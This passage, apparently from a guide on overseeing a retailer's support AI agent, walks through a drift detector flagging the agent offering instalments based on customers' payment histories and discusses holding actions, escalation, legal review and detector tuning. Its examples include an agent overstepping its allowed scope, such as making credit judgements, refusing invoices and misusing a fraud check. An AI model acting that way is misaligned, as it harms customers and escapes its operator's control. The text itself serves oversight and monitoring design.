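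The retailer can measure this by occasionally adding realistic test cases to the queue and counting how many its employees recognise. It also needs to read some runs that raised no alert. The detector misses about one crossing every two days, so a random sample of 500 unflagged runs from one day's traffic would have only about a 2.5% chance of including a missed crossing. Customer complaints and invoice refusals would be better places to look.

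### Following one alert

The support agent reads the payment history of a customer who owes €240, then tries to offer the customer three monthly instalments of €80. This sequence triggers a path rule, which raises an alert before `offer_payment_plan` runs. The software holds the offer and tells the customer that an employee will reply, but lets unrelated refunds continue.

Holding the case makes sense here because a short delay does little harm and the customer could reasonably rely on an offer once it arrived. The retailer should decide in advance how long a case may wait and who takes it when the usual reviewer is away. If the time runs out, the case should go to another employee, because automatic approval would let cases through unreviewed when staff are busy. If the retailer had found the run in a log review the next morning, it would instead have to decide whether to honour the offer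 and whether to suspend the tool for other customers.

An operator doesn't need to know how often this happens before it holds one offer. Mirto and colleagues separate the decision to block an action from the estimate of a long-run rate. In their example from industry, two unsafe recommendations out of 25 give a rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%, and the uncertainty is larger if the recommendations influence one another. Such a rate can help show whether the agent has changed, but the operator should block a clearly forbidden action the first time it occurs.

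The employee then gathers the evidence, including the customer's messages, the trace, the late payments that the tool returned, the proposed offer, and the versions of the prompt, model and memory in use. The retailer should preserve this material before it is due to be deleted, restrict access to it, and note any gaps in the records. The employee also searches for similar runs, because finding twelve payment plans in June, for example, would mean the case was not an isolated mistake.

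The detector's explanation could influence the employee's answers to the three questions about credit judgements, so it helps to answer them before reading it. For the payment plan, all three answers are yes, so the case goes to a lawyer. The employee doesn't have to decide whether the EU AI Act applies.

An alert can lead to four decisions:

| Decision | Example | What happens to the agent | What happens to the baseline |
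|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | It reads an order twice before a refund | It continues | The retailer allows repeated reads |
| New workflow to document | It tells a customer where a parcel is | It continues after a quick test | The retailer adds the workflow and its purpose |
| Legal reassessment | It offers instalments based on ability to pay | Employees take over these requests | Nothing changes until the review ends |
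| Stop | It refuses invoices because customers seem short of money | It loses the ability to refuse invoices | The retailer adds a rule against this use |

For the payment plan, Nannini and colleagues recommend a written internal procedure for deciding whether a detected change is a substantial modification. The procedure should name the person who decides and the evidence they need, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is working that day. It should also cover customers the agent has already assessed. An employee may need to reconsider earlier refusals, even if the retailer has since corrected the agent.

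The lawyer might conclude that the retailer can offer everyone the same instalments without looking at payment histories. The retailer would then remove the assessment, test the new workflow and document it. If the retailer wants individual credit decisions instead, it has to prepare for the duties that come with them before letting the agent resume.

Adding harmless variations to the baseline is the main way to reduce future false alerts. If repeated order look-ups cause 120 of the 200 false alerts a day, the retailer can raise precision from 4.5% to about 11% by allowing them, without changing the detector. The new baseline entry should cover only repeated reads, because allowing all repeated calls would also permit four refunds in a row.

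Someone other than the employee who dismissed the alert should approve the change, and the retailer should record the date and reason. Before using the new baseline, the retailer should rerun the detector on a saved set of cases that includes the payment plan, the misused fraud check and the four refunds. If the detector no longer flags a case it used to flag, the new description is too broad.
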